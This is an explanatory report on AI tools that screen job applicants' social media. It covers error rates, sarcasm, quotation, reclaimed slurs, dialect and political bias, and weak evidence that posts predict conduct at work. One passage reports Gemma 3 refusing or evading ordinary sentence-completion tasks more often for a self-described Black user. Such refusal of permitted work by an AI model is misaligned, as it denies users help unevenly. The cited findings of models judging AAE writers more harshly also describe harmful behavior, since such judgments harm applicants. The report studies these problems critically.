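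However, the rates probably don't carry over directly to screening. Most posts are mundane, such as birthday greetings, holiday photographs and complaints about trains, and are easier to classify than the harmless posts in a hate speech collection. The test covered only hate speech, not drugs, nudity or disparagement of an employer, and the services may have improved since 2024. Screening firms can also choose stricter cutoffs and pay analysts to check the flags.

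The kinds of mistake these services make are more likely to carry over to screening. Hartmann and colleagues found that the services wrongly flagged counter-speech (replies that challenge hate speech) and slurs that members of a group use among themselves. Both contain the same words as attacks but aren't meant as attacks, and an applicant's history can include many such posts. The services also made more errors on posts about some groups than others.

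### Sarcasm, quotation and missing context

Often only a reader who knows the writer or the situation can tell whether a post is sarcastic. "Lovely, another all-hands about our values" could come from an enthusiastic employee or from one about to resign.

*SarcasmReasoner* (2026) measured how well several openly available models recognize sarcasm from text, sound and video. It reports macro-F1, a score that combines precision and recall and gives equal weight to sarcastic and sincere examples. Coin flips would score about 50% if half the examples were sarcastic. The best model without special training, Qwen3-Omni-30B Thinking, scored 63.1% on one collection and 64.5% on the other. Older classifiers trained for the task scored 70.1% and 73.7%. Training a smaller language model specifically on sarcasm raised its scores from 54.6% to 72.1% on the first collection and from 52.2% to 77.1% on the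 second.

SarcasmBench, an earlier study described in *The Register Gap* (2026), had a similar result. GPT-4 did worse than smaller models trained to detect sarcasm, and asking it to reason step by step could make its answers worse. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and the models in *SarcasmReasoner* are far from the strongest of 2026, which probably do better. But a screening firm may not use the strongest models, because it has to process thousands of items for a $29 report.

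Many sarcasm tests also leave out the context that a person would use. Of the four common collections in *RAM-SD* (2026), only the one made from television shows includes the surrounding conversation, while the two from Reddit and the one from Twitter contain single posts. Scores on these single-post collections are a fair guide to software that processes posts one at a time, but they may underrate a system that gets the whole thread. In some research cited in *The Register Gap*, giving language models retrieved background information improved sarcasm detection by up to 9.87%.

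The signs of sarcasm also differ between places. In Nigerian online discussion, a switch from Standard English into Pidgin can itself signal sarcasm, according to *The Register Gap*, and tests built from American or British English don't capture this. A model could interpret every word correctly and still classify the remark as sincere.

Quotation is a simpler problem in principle, because the text often contains a clue such as quotation marks or "he said to me", but moderation software has handled it badly. Hartmann and colleagues cite earlier research in which Perspective often classified legitimate replies to antisemitic posts as hateful. A language model that can read the whole thread should do better, but people often quote without a marker. They post a screenshot of an abusive message, or repeat a politician's sentence and expect their followers to recognize it.

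Memes add pictures to this difficulty. The caption "me on my way to work" is alarming over a photograph of a man with a rifle, unless the man is a well-known film character, so the software also has to recognize the film. Ferretly says it covers memes but gives no error rates for them.

Old posts are hard to judge because meanings change. The OK hand sign became associated with white supremacists around 2017, so someone who made it in a 2012 photograph almost certainly just meant OK. A model that receives the picture without its date can't take this into account. Context also disappears over the years, as links break and other people delete their half of a conversation. Fisher Phillips warns that AI tools may misread humor, quotes and historical posts, and recommends that employers let candidates explain a post before rejecting them. The firm offers no measurements, but the candidate's explanation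 may be the only way to recover context that is no longer online.

Fama covers more than 30 languages and Ferretly many more, but neither company's product page gives an error rate for any of them. Hartmann and colleagues note that, in the studies that have checked, moderation software often performs worse in languages other than English. An employer that screens people in several languages could therefore wrongly flag some applicants more often than others who posted similar things.

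### From posts to people

At a false positive rate of 0.1% per item, Denise could expect two wrong flags among her 2,000 items, and people with longer histories could expect more. An applicant who has posted, commented or liked something once a day since the spring of 2013 now has about 5,000 items. If all of them are harmless, the software will wrongly flag five on average at the same rate, and the chance of at least one wrong flag is 99.3% (1 − 0.999^5000). At a rate of 0.01%, the chance is still 39%.

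The number of posts matters as much as the error rate. At an error rate of 0.01% per post, someone with 500 harmless posts has only a 5% chance of being wrongly flagged. Differences in how much people post could explain part of the variation between industries. In 2025, Fama found misconduct risks in 33.6% of screenings in media and entertainment, compared with 6.45% overall. People in media may behave worse online, but they probably also post more, which alone would produce more flags, both right and wrong.

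These calculations assume that errors are independent, so that one wrong flag doesn't make another more likely. In practice errors cluster, because people repeat themselves. A horror fan writes about murder every week, and a hunter posts dozens of pictures with a rifle. Suppose that 1,000 people have 5,000 harmless items each and that the software makes 5,000 wrong flags, again a rate of 0.1%. If the errors were independent, about 993 people would get at least one. If all the errors fell on 100 people, those people would get 50 each, and the other 900 would get none.

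Clustering therefore reduces the number of people with wrong flags but harms each of them more. An employer may dismiss a single odd flag as a mistake, but 50 look like a pattern of behavior. Attaching a stranger's account to the applicant can have the same effect, since all of the stranger's flags are then attributed to the applicant. An employer can't tell from a vendor's false positive rate per post whether the wrong flags are spread across many people or concentrated on a few.

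Employers make decisions about people, so it makes more sense to measure accuracy per person than per post. Suppose a firm screens 1,000 people, of whom 20 have posted something in the categories it screens for. The software flags 90% of these 20, which is 18 people, and wrongly flags 10% of the other 980, which is 98. Only 18 of the 116 people flagged are flagged correctly, a precision of 15.5%. Even wrongly flagging as few as 10% of people requires very accurate software if they have long posting histories. If each person has 5,000 harmless items, the software can wrongly flag only about one item in 47,000, assuming independent errors.

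The firm can raise the cutoff, with the same trade-off as in account matching, or keep the low cutoff and have a person review the flags. The first row of this table repeats the example, and the other two use invented but plausible rates:

| Method | Right flags | Wrong flags | Missed cases | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low cutoff (finds 90%, wrongly flags 10%) | 18 | 98 | 2 | 15.5% |
| High cutoff (finds 60%, wrongly flags 1%) | 12 | 10 | 8 | 55% |
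| Low cutoff, then a reviewer who removes 90% of wrong flags and 10% of right ones | 16 | 10 | 4 | 62% |

In this example, using a reviewer leads to as few wrong flags as the high cutoff and half as many missed cases. This result depends on the reviewer carefully checking the flags on 116 people, most of which are wrong. A reviewer who gets used to dismissing flags may dismiss a real threat, and one who trusts the software may approve nearly every flag.

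Whether missed posts or wrong flags matter more depends on the category. Missing a threat to attack colleagues could be far worse than making a reviewer read a few jokes wrongly flagged as threats. Missing a photograph of someone drinking beer does the employer no harm, so even a small number of wrong flags for alcohol is hard to justify.

A clean report also gives the employer less information than it seems to. With the low cutoff, 884 people have no flag, and two of them are missed cases. An unflagged applicant has a 99.8% chance of being harmless, up from 98% before the screening.

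### What "99% accurate" can mean

Fama's entry on Hunt Scanlon, a website about executive recruiting, advertises "accuracy rates of 99%+" for Fama 360, its product for screening senior candidates. Accuracy normally means the share of all decisions that are right, but those decisions could be about people or about posts. If the software classified 99% of people correctly, it would wrongly flag at most one person in 100. Fama flags about 6.5 people per 100 overall, and at that rate at least 84% of the flags would be right. If the software instead classified 99% of posts correctly, a person with 2,000 posts could expect about 20 errors.

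Accuracy is a poor measure when true cases are rare. In the example with 1,000 people, the software with the low cutoff classifies 900 correctly, so it is 90% accurate, but a program that never flagged anyone would be 98% accurate.

People disagree about what counts as a threat or as prejudice, which also limits how accurate any system can score. To measure accuracy, people label a set of test posts and count how often the software's answers match the labels. Suppose two annotators label the same posts as threats or not, and disagree on 10% of them. One of them must be wrong about each disputed post, so on average each is wrong about at least 5% of the posts. Even perfect software would then match their labels no more than 95% of the time on average. For many disputed posts there may be no right answer, because two managers can agree on all the facts about a joke about violence and still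 differ on whether it is threatening or funny.

This limit barely affects accuracy across a person's whole posting history, because most posts, such as photographs of lunch, are clearly harmless. It matters for the few posts that might deserve a flag, which are the ones an employer pays to know about. A vendor could truthfully report 99% accuracy across all posts even if its software did little better than chance on those few.

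Researchers often leave out posts that annotators disagree about. For their overall results on long comments, Hartmann and colleagues used only comments that all annotators had labeled the same way. This gives a clear standard for judging the services, but it makes the test easier than real screening. Amazon's service still wrongly flagged 7.5% of the comments that all annotators had labeled harmless.

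Label errors do even more damage in rare categories. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 test posts are real threats, and that annotators recognize 90 of them but wrongly label 1% of the other 9,900 as threats. They would label 189 posts as threats, 99 of which are harmless. Software that flagged only the real threats would appear to miss more than half of the labeled cases. Software trained on these labels could learn to repeat the annotators' mistakes, which would raise its score.

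Fama's analysts are supposed to recognize parody, context, sarcasm and innuendo "so that nothing is misinterpreted", according to a company description quoted by the CFPB. Analysts can remove obvious mistakes, such as a flag on the word "trans". But when careful people disagree about whether a joke is a threat, the report contains one analyst's opinion, and the employer sees it as a flag like any other.

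## Whose posts are misread

Screening software can be fairly accurate on average and still wrongly flag some groups of applicants much more often than others. Its errors depend partly on the dialect or language a person writes in, and partly on the groups and words their posts mention. Even a small difference in the error rate per post adds up over many posts. If errors are independent, an applicant with 500 harmless posts has a 39% chance of at least one wrong flag when the software wrongly flags 0.1% of such posts, and a 63% chance when it wrongly flags 0.2%.

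### How software learns the wrong signals

Classifiers repeat the mistakes of the people who labeled their training posts. Many labelers misjudge African American English (AAE), a dialect with consistent rules, in which "he be working" means that he works regularly. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap et al., 2019) found that features of AAE correlated with higher toxicity ratings in several widely used datasets. Models trained on these datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in AAE or its writer identified as African American. Labelers who knew that a tweet was probably in AAE were significantly less likely to call it offensive, which suggests that some labelers had misread the dialect.

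Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five collections of labeled tweets. All the classifiers tended to label tweets in African American English (AAE) as abusive at substantially higher rates than tweets in standard American English, so a developer could not have avoided the problem by switching between these collections.

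Words that name a group cause a related error. "Gay" and "Muslim" appear often in abusive posts, and if the training examples include too few ordinary uses, a classifier learns to treat the word itself as a sign of abuse. Someone who writes about being gay can then collect flags for it. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested a list of offensive words on hateful statements that contained no slurs or swearing. The few it caught, it caught largely through words like "gay" and "black", and the same words produced its wrong flags. Deleting them from the list would therefore cost much of what little it detects. (Two of the three researchers work for Tuteliq, a company that builds such systems.)

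Some groups have also reclaimed slurs used against them, and say them to each other in affection or pride. Training examples contain many attacks that use these words and few friendly uses. Sabadin and colleagues describe a 2021 test in which four models correctly classified only 18% to 40% of harmless reclaimed slurs, but classified harmless swearing almost perfectly. They also describe a study of tweets by prominent American drag queens, who often trade mock insults. In that study, a toxicity-scoring service rated a significant number of the drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists.

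### Dialect and judgments of character

Language models learn mostly from ordinary text rather than labeled examples, but they have also absorbed prejudice about dialect. The best-known evidence comes from Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, which appeared in Nature the same year. They gave models a text in African American English (AAE) or standard English and asked them to describe the person who would say it. According to Gupta, in *AI generates harsher punishments for people who use Black dialect*, the models produced words such as "brilliant" and "ambitious" when the prompt openly mentioned Black people, but "suspicious", "aggressive" and "ignorant" when only the dialect hinted at race. The models also matched AAE speakers with less prestigious jobs.

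The models included GPT-4 and several older ones. Developers had used human feedback to curb open racism, but this had no effect on the dialect bias, according to the University of Chicago's *AI is biased against speakers of African American English, study finds*. The finding matters most for screening products that describe applicants as well as flag posts. Ferretly's AI-written summaries, for example, could describe a person as aggressive because of how they write.

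Newer models have the same problem. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on 35 pairs of short texts that said the same thing in AAE and in standard English. The models answered yes-or-no questions about each text. The table shows the average change in the share of "yes" answers when the text was in AAE.

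| Question | Change in "yes" answers (percentage points) | Models with a change in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Is the tone professional? | −77.4 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the writer educated? | −68.8 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the writer hireable? | −30.5 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the text angry? | +15.3 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the text toxic? | +9.1 | 18 of 19 |

Toxicity is the closest of these to what a screening firm flags, and it has the smallest gap, though nine points would still be a lot across a whole posting history. But the figure comes from 20 pairs of messages, and Törnberg created the AAE versions by systematically applying features from published descriptions of the dialect. Real posts may contain fewer of these features and so produce a smaller gap.

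In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate 2,019 real tweets in African American English (AAE), along with standard English versions written by paid workers. The models scored each text from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, including rudeness and aggression. When the models rated the texts separately, those in AAE received worse scores on nearly every trait, though most of the differences were small or moderate. The differences grew when a model rated both versions together, by about 52% on average for DeepSeek-V3. An employer that has a model compare two applicants' posts may therefore put AAE writers at a greater disadvantage than one that has each post rated separately. But applicants' posts also differ in content, which could make dialect matter less than it did in these matched pairs.

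This is hard to correct with better instructions. Naming the dialect helped human labelers in 2019, but it increased the gap for two of the three models when they compared tweets side by side. Kondapally and colleagues also trained a small Llama model to give both versions of a tweet the same scores. In side-by-side comparisons, this training reduced the gap on four traits, including rudeness and aggression, but increased it on the other eight.

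The penalty extends beyond American dialects. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) reports that, in a test about housing, ten models linked statements in both AAE and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives than the same statements in standard American English. Standard Nigerian English, which has more prestige in Nigeria, did better in some contexts. This suggests the models respond to a dialect's status as well as to the nationality or race it implies. Because the test concerned housing, the size of the effect in screening is unknown.

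### When models favor minority groups

Results can reverse when a name reveals the person's background. In a second experiment, Törnberg gave the same 19 models 211 short biographies and changed only the first name. Every model rated people with Black names as more hireable than people with white names, by 3.1 percentage points on average. The advantage for Arab names was 7.6 points and was statistically significant in 12 of the 19 models.

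The advantage did not extend to judgments of character. The models rated people with Black names as 6 points less self-disciplined and 1.2 points more aggressive, although the difference in aggression was statistically significant in only one model. Törnberg suggests that developers trained their models specifically against discrimination by name in hiring, which is easy to test for, and overcorrected. The results fit this explanation, but the experiment couldn't confirm it.

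A vendor could therefore swap the names on otherwise identical posts, find no disadvantage for Black applicants, and conclude that its product was fair. The product could still penalize applicants for their dialect. In Törnberg's data, the dialect penalty for hireability was about ten times the advantage from a Black name.

Stating an identity outright can also make a model more likely to refuse or evade a task. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) had two models complete sentences for users who either stated their race and job or wrote the instruction in a dialect. One model, Gemma 3, sometimes refused or evaded the task, for instance by asking for the full prompt. It was 7.5 percentage points more likely to do so when the user claimed to be a Black man than when he claimed to be white. The difference almost disappeared when the user wrote the instruction in AAE without stating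 an identity.

Out of about 2,200 prompts each, Gemma evaded 630 from the self-described Black user, 116 in AAE and 95 in standard English with no stated identity. Haq and Saldías conclude that dialect gets around the model's safety training, but most of the drop from 630 seems to have come from leaving out the personal details rather than from using the dialect. The experiment measured how models reply to users, not how they flag posts. Even so, it gives a reason to test dialect and stated identity separately, since a good result for one is little evidence of a good result for the other.

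### What remains when the wording is the same

A higher error rate for one group can come from the words in the test rather than from the group. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, separated the two using HateCheck, a collection of 3,728 short statements that people have labeled as hateful or harmless. Many of the statements come from templates that repeat the same sentence about women, Muslims, Black people and four other groups. In September 2026 they ran the collection through four inexpensive models from Chinese developers, which a firm processing thousands of posts might choose.

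One model, GLM-5.3-Flash, wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Part of this gap may come from the test set, HateCheck, because 8 of the 13 wrongly flagged statements about Black people contained reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups. When Wang and Song compared sentences that differed only in the group named, the model wrongly flagged those about Black people 3.6 percentage points more often than the others. That difference amounts to three or four of the 96 harmless templates, and its margin of error runs from 0.2 to 7.8 points.

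So most of the original gap came from particular words, and a test with more reclaimed slurs would have shown a larger gap. The cause matters to anyone trying to fix the software, because extra training on neutral posts about Black people would do little for posts with reclaimed slurs. It matters less to applicants, because their wording isn't held constant in real life, and someone who uses such words with friends will receive the extra flags whatever the cause.

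The differences in missed hate speech remained when the wording was the same. Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 points more often than identical statements about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often. Hy4 classified "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, but the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. Adding a definition that explicitly covered sex did not reliably close the gap. An applicant who insults women could pass screening more easily than one who writes the same things about another group, and the women who later work with that person would bear the risk. All four models scored above 95% on balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless statements, so a vendor that checked only this figure would have missed the gap.

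MiniMax M3.1 Flash wrongly flagged 27 of 173 counter-speech statements (about 16%), which quoted hate speech in order to challenge it. Its explanations often identified the quoted words as a quotation, but it flagged the statements anyway. Denise's post about the stranger's insult could be flagged in the same way. The errors were spread evenly across the groups under attack, but they may still affect applicants who often receive abuse more than others, since they probably quote and answer it more.

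A firm that had people review only the uncertain cases would miss most of MiniMax's errors, because the model's reported confidence was at least 90% for 84% of them.

### Reclaimed slurs and who is speaking

Members of a community often disagree with each other about reclaimed slurs. For *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) collected 300 posts containing the n-word, an anti-gay slur or the b-word, an insult for women. They recruited 21 people from the Black, LGBTQIA+ and women's communities to judge how each post used the word and whether moderation software should report it as hate speech. On a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the judges' agreement was only 0.06 for the n-word, 0.15 for the anti-gay slur and 0.21 for the b-word.

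Their answers also depended on who they imagined had written the post. The researchers compared these answers with scores from Perspective, one of the moderation services that Hartmann and colleagues tested. For the n-word, Perspective's scores fit posts by outsiders better than posts by Black users. On average, its score differed by 0.14 from the share of judges who would report the post when they supposed the writer was an outsider, and by 0.42 when they supposed the writer was Black.

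Language models still misread reclaimed slurs. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, ran the same 300 posts through four general language models and four models built for moderation. Agreement with the judges' majority ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is again chance. For the n-word, only one model scored above zero, at 0.04. WildGuard, one of the moderation models, classified every reclaimed use as harmful. Explaining reclaimed language in the prompt improved four models' scores and worsened two. ShieldGemma improved the most, but mainly because it gave lower harm scores to both reclaimed and hateful uses, so it would also have missed more abuse.

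The judges disagreed so much among themselves that even a perfect system would often differ from them, which partly explains the low agreement. The models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, were also fairly old. WildGuard's total failure is harder to excuse, because the judges considered about 59% of the posts reclaimed.

Screening firms often have a photograph or other clue to the applicant's race, which could help a model classify a slur as reclaimed or not. But using it would mean judging the same words differently depending on race, which has legal risks of its own. Without it, the model has to infer the slur's use from the post, or a person has to ask the applicant. An employer could also limit the category to slurs aimed at a person, which would exclude many friendly uses without requiring anyone to know the writer's race.

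### Fewer wrong flags can mean worse reading

Sabadin and colleagues tested five openly available systems in 11 languages, using harmless statements that resemble hate speech and hateful statements without slurs or swearing. Qwen3Guard 8B, a safety model from 2025, wrongly flagged 26.2% of the harmless statements in English and 19.9% of those in Hindi written in Latin letters. It also missed 77.1% of the hateful statements in Hindi, compared with 8.6% in English, so it flagged fewer harmless statements in Hindi mainly because it recognized less of what was written in Hindi, whether harmless or hateful.

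Larger models did not close this gap. They were much better than a small one at ranking hateful statements above harmless ones in nine languages, but barely better in Arabic and romanized Hindi. The rates probably don't carry over to screening, because the statements were deliberately difficult and developers had built the safety models to check chatbot requests, not social media posts. An employer that compares a tool's performance across languages should still look at missed cases and wrong flags together.

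### Political and religious views

Some employers order screening for politics as a category, and political insults can also fall under harassment or intolerance. It therefore matters whether models flag equivalent posts from the left and the right equally often. Two papers from 2025 address closely related questions but don't settle this one.

*Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) reports an experiment in which models given left-leaning or right-leaning personas looked for hate speech against political groups. Llama-3.1-8B flagged more posts with a left-leaning persona, whichever side the posts attacked. In two larger models, each persona was more sensitive to attacks on its own side. Instructions can therefore push a model in either direction, and an employer's policy in the prompt could conceivably do the same. The result doesn't show how a model behaves without a persona.

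The other paper, *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025), concerns sentiment, meaning how positive or negative a text is about someone. It reports that models assigned more negative sentiment to right-wing and far-right politicians than to left-wing and centrist ones, and that the difference was greater in larger models. A product that scores emotional tone, as Ferretly's did in 2019, might therefore rate posts about right-wing politicians as more negative. That could hurt the politicians' supporters or their critics, depending on how the employer uses the score.

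A more direct test would give the model an ordinary screening prompt and paired posts, such as "Republicans are parasites" and "Democrats are parasites", and count how often it flags each. Neither paper does this, so they are weak evidence either that screening software favors one side or that it is neutral.

Sometimes the dispute is over what counts as hate speech. HateCheck labels "Allowing any more immigrants into government will ruin our country" as hateful, while Hy4 classified it as legitimate political commentary. When Wang and Song added a definition that didn't list immigrants as a protected group, Hy4 missed 13 more hateful statements about immigrants, and its output gave the omission as the reason. By choosing which groups its policy lists, an employer may therefore be deciding which political opinions the software flags.

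There is less evidence on religion. In the same test, none of the four models clearly missed hateful statements about Muslims more often than identical statements about other groups. But the test included no other religious group, and it didn't examine posts written by Muslims. The result doesn't show whether AI screening would flag a devout applicant's posts, such as a quotation from scripture about sexual morality, more often than a secular applicant's posts on the same subject.

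### Hiding protected traits from the employer

Screening firms usually remove signs of protected traits from the report, but only after the model has screened the original posts. If the model flagged a post because of its dialect, the employer receives the flag without the information that might explain it.

A firm could remove signs of ethnicity and gender earlier, but removing enough of them would be hard. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo et al., 2026) tested this with résumés in Singapore. The researchers generated 100 résumés without names and made 40 versions of each, keeping the qualifications the same but varying the languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies to suggest a Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian man or woman. Models recovered the intended ethnicity almost perfectly, with macro-F1 scores from 0.925 to 0.997 out of 1, and the intended gender with scores from 0.911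 to 0.980.

Languages alone were enough to reveal ethnicity, while activities, volunteering and hobbies revealed gender. Some of these other details, such as volunteering at a mosque, are also strong hints of ethnicity, but the researchers always removed languages last, so they didn't measure how well a model could guess ethnicity from the other details alone.

The details also affected the outcomes. Across 18 models, résumés suggesting a Chinese man most often ranked first among the eight groups, and those suggesting Indian or Malay applicants tended to rank last. The gap between the best and worst groups averaged 6 to 7 percentage points, both in direct comparisons and in the share of jobs for which a group received the top score. The average gap grew slightly when models had to explain their decisions, although the effect varied by model.

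Some of the details might matter for a job, since a robotics club, for example, suggests technical interest. But when Tan and colleagues changed only the stated language, the Chinese version still won most often in all four models they tested, although none of the jobs explicitly required a language. They deliberately chose stereotypical details, so the gaps show that models can react to such clues but don't measure how much discrimination ordinary applicants face.

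Social media posts reveal far more than a few lines on a résumé. A feed may include religious holidays, relatives' names, the language of a birthday greeting and hundreds of photographs. An employer can tell applicants to leave hobbies off a résumé, but a social media screening assesses exactly this kind of material. Dialect is especially hard to hide because it affects the wording and grammar of the posts. A firm could have a model rewrite every post in standard English before flagging, but Haq and Saldías cite research in which models routinely distorted the sentiment of text in African American English (AAE). A bad rewrite could make a friendly post hostile, and the employer would be judging the applicant by words they didn't write.

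## Whether posts predict conduct at work, and how employers use them

An employer who rejects someone over a flagged post usually assumes that the post reveals a lasting trait and that people with this trait behave worse at work. Both assumptions can be false even when the software has categorized the post correctly. Someone photographed in a beer garden may drink only twice a year, and many people who drink every weekend are polite to customers at work.

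Whatever a post reveals about the writer's character, it can damage an employer's reputation if customers are likely to find it and blame the company. This concern applies only to posts that people might plausibly connect with the employer, which excludes most of what people posted under nicknames years ago.

### Recruiters' ratings and later job performance

The most direct test is to have recruiters rate people's profiles and later compare those ratings with the people's job performance. *Social Media for Selection?* (Van Iddekinge, Lanivich and colleagues, 2016) reports such a test of 416 students at an American university who were about to look for jobs. The researchers saved the students' Facebook profiles, and 86 recruiters rated how suitable each student seemed. About a year later, supervisors rated the job performance of 142 of the students.

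The recruiters' ratings didn't predict job performance or who would quit. Their correlations with the supervisors' performance ratings were between −.13 and −.04, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relationship. A negative correlation means that students the recruiters preferred tended to do worse, but these were too close to zero to distinguish from no relationship.

Supervisors gave nearly everyone high marks (an average of 6.52, apparently out of 7), which makes performance hard to predict from anything and could explain why the recruiters' suitability ratings did not predict it. But in the same data, Van Iddekinge and colleagues found that overall performance had a correlation of .23 with students' college admission test scores and .31 with their confidence in their own abilities. The margin of error for the recruiters' ratings put that correlation between −.25 and .09, so looking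 at profiles could have helped a little, but probably less than asking for a test score.

The recruiters in the study saw material that students had shared only with friends, which favored screening, but they had no résumés and no particular job in mind, which worked against it. An earlier study of 56 students, which Van Iddekinge and colleagues describe, had more encouraging results. Ratings of emotional stability and agreeableness based on Facebook profiles correlated with job performance, though ratings of three other traits did not.

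Telling recruiters what to look for did not improve their predictions in *What's on job seekers' social media sites?* (Zhang, Van Iddekinge and colleagues, 2020). In that study, 18 recruiters rated 81 job seekers however they liked. Another 42 recruiters took a 20-minute training course, spent 15 minutes on each profile, and scored five defined traits, with two recruiters for each job seeker. The correlation between recruiters' ratings and how well people did their assigned tasks was .07 for the untrained recruiters and −.06 for the trained ones.

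This evidence is weaker than it looks. With only 81 people, the true correlation for the untrained recruiters could be as high as about .28. The job seekers also came from the earlier study, so the result is not an independent confirmation. However, the trained recruiters barely agreed with each other. Their agreement ranged from .13 for stress tolerance to .33 for written communication, where 1 is perfect. If trained recruiters disagree this much about the same profile, an applicant's rating depends heavily on who reads it.

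### What recruiters react to

Zhang and colleagues also recorded what 266 job seekers of all ages had on their Facebook pages. In a separate group of 140 students, they compared each page's content with recruiters' ratings, on a five-point scale, of how hireable the person seemed. For content that can appear more than once, such as alcohol, the rating difference is for each step up in frequency.

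| Content | Share of the 266 pages | Difference in rating |
|---|---|---|
| Profanity | 51.1% | −0.32 |
| Religious belief | 41.4% | −0.37 |
| Alcohol | 25.6% | −0.18 |
| Sexual behavior | 15.0% | −0.50 |
| Violence | 10.2% | −0.99 |
| Drugs | 7.1% | −0.73 |
| Work-related training or skills | 4.9% | +1.01 |
| Negative attitudes or behavior at work | 3.0% | −0.73 |

The pages contained little about work and a lot about private life. Gender and race were apparent on every page, and sexual orientation on 58.6%. Recruiters gave higher ratings to women and to people in relationships. These are correlations, so recruiters may have disliked something else about people who posted about religion.

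Nearly every kind of bad content lowered the ratings. Among the kinds of good content, training, education and writing skill raised them, but volunteering and sports did not. *Social Media Snooping On Job Applicants* (Becton, Walker and colleagues, 2019) likewise found that unprofessional profiles lowered recruiters' evaluations, while professional ones had little or no effect. Most applicants therefore have more to lose than to gain when an employer looks them up.

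The recruiters in these studies had firm opinions about swearing and drinking, but their overall ratings did not measurably predict later performance. A model that copied their judgments perfectly would have the same weakness. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) argues that agreement with human raters is a poor test of a résumé-screening model because the raters may be wrong too. The paper instead uses pairs of résumés in which one candidate clearly has more of the required qualifications, and Claude Sonnet 4 chose that candidate 96% of the time. There is no obvious way to create such pairs from posts, because two applicants' photos of themselves drinking don't show which of them would be the better employee.

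### Whether flagged posts predict misconduct

Employers buy screening mainly to avoid harassment, violence and scandal, and someone can be good at a job and still harass colleagues. The closest study of whether profiles predict such behavior is *Is What You See What You Get?* (Becton, Walker and colleagues, 2019). The researchers examined the profiles of 146 business students for compromising content and asked the students about their own misconduct at work, workplace accidents and drinking. Students with alcohol or drug content on their profiles drank more and were more likely to drink heavily, but profile content was unrelated to misconduct or accidents at work.

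So the posts accurately reflected people's drinking but did not predict their behavior at work. The students may have hidden their worst conduct from the researchers, and 146 people are too few to study rare behavior. The researchers also looked for profanity, alcohol and drugs rather than threats or harassment. It's quite plausible that people who harass strangers online are more likely to harass colleagues, but no study seems to have followed them into their jobs.

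Screening firms' published figures have not filled this gap. Fama's figures for 2025 cover how many people had flagged posts, but not what those people later did at work. Its examples of employees whose posts embarrassed their companies show that posts can cause harm, but not that they predict other misconduct. Employers also learn little from their own rejections, because they never see how the rejected applicants would have behaved.

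Even if posts do predict misconduct, screening them could be of limited use. Suppose an employer hires 1,000 people, 65 of whom have flagged posts. Over the next year, 3% of the flagged people and 1% of the others commit serious misconduct. The flagged people are three times as likely to do so, but only about two of them do. Rejecting all 65 would turn away about 63 people who would have behaved well, and about nine of the roughly 11 cases would still happen. That might be reasonable for a job with children or weapons, but it would be hard to defend for a call center.

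A study would need several thousand hires to detect a difference of this size reliably. A large screening firm could run one by persuading some customers to collect reports without using them, then comparing the flags with disciplinary records. It would have to analyze threats and profanity separately, since a strong result for one could hide the fact that the other does not predict misconduct.

### Inferring personality from posts

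Language models can also guess at personality directly. Most researchers use the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Employers care most about conscientiousness, which includes being organized and self-disciplined, because it predicts job performance modestly but fairly consistently.

In *Large language models can infer psychological dispositions of social media users*, Peters and Matz (2024) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 up to 200 Facebook updates from each of 1,000 people who had also taken a 100-question personality test. The models' scores correlated with the test results at .29 on average. A correlation of that size would place about 59% of people in the correct half, higher or lower, on a trait, compared with 50% for a coin flip. GPT-4's lowest correlation was .26, for conscientiousness.

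The models were still about as accurate as the users' friends. For 68 of the users, a Facebook friend had answered a short questionnaire about them, and those answers had an average correlation of .30 with the users' own. The result is impressive as research because the models had no special training for the task, but it's much less impressive as a basis for rejecting a particular person.

Later studies have not found much higher accuracy. Marengo, Montag and Settanni (2025), in *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on two years of posts by 1,214 Italian Facebook users. Even when averaged across both models and both years, the ratings correlated only weakly to moderately with users' own questionnaire answers, from .18 for neuroticism to .31 for openness, with .23 for conscientiousness. The correlations were low partly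 because the questionnaire had only two questions per trait. Correcting for this would raise the figure for conscientiousness to about .31.

The two models' descriptions matched each other, with correlations from .58 to .83, far more closely than they matched people's descriptions of themselves. Both models may have relied on the same stereotypes, for example that someone who posts party photographs is outgoing. An employer who gets the same description from two models could easily mistake the match for evidence that the description is accurate.

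Models are no more reliable when asked for yes-or-no judgments. In *Mind Reading or Misreading?*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 and four small open models whether a text showed a trait, and found no combination of model and instructions that was consistently reliable. Adding detailed descriptions of the traits made the models more likely to answer yes. Newer models may do better than the ones in these studies, which are all now old. But people choose what to post, and no model can detect a trait that someone's posts don't show.

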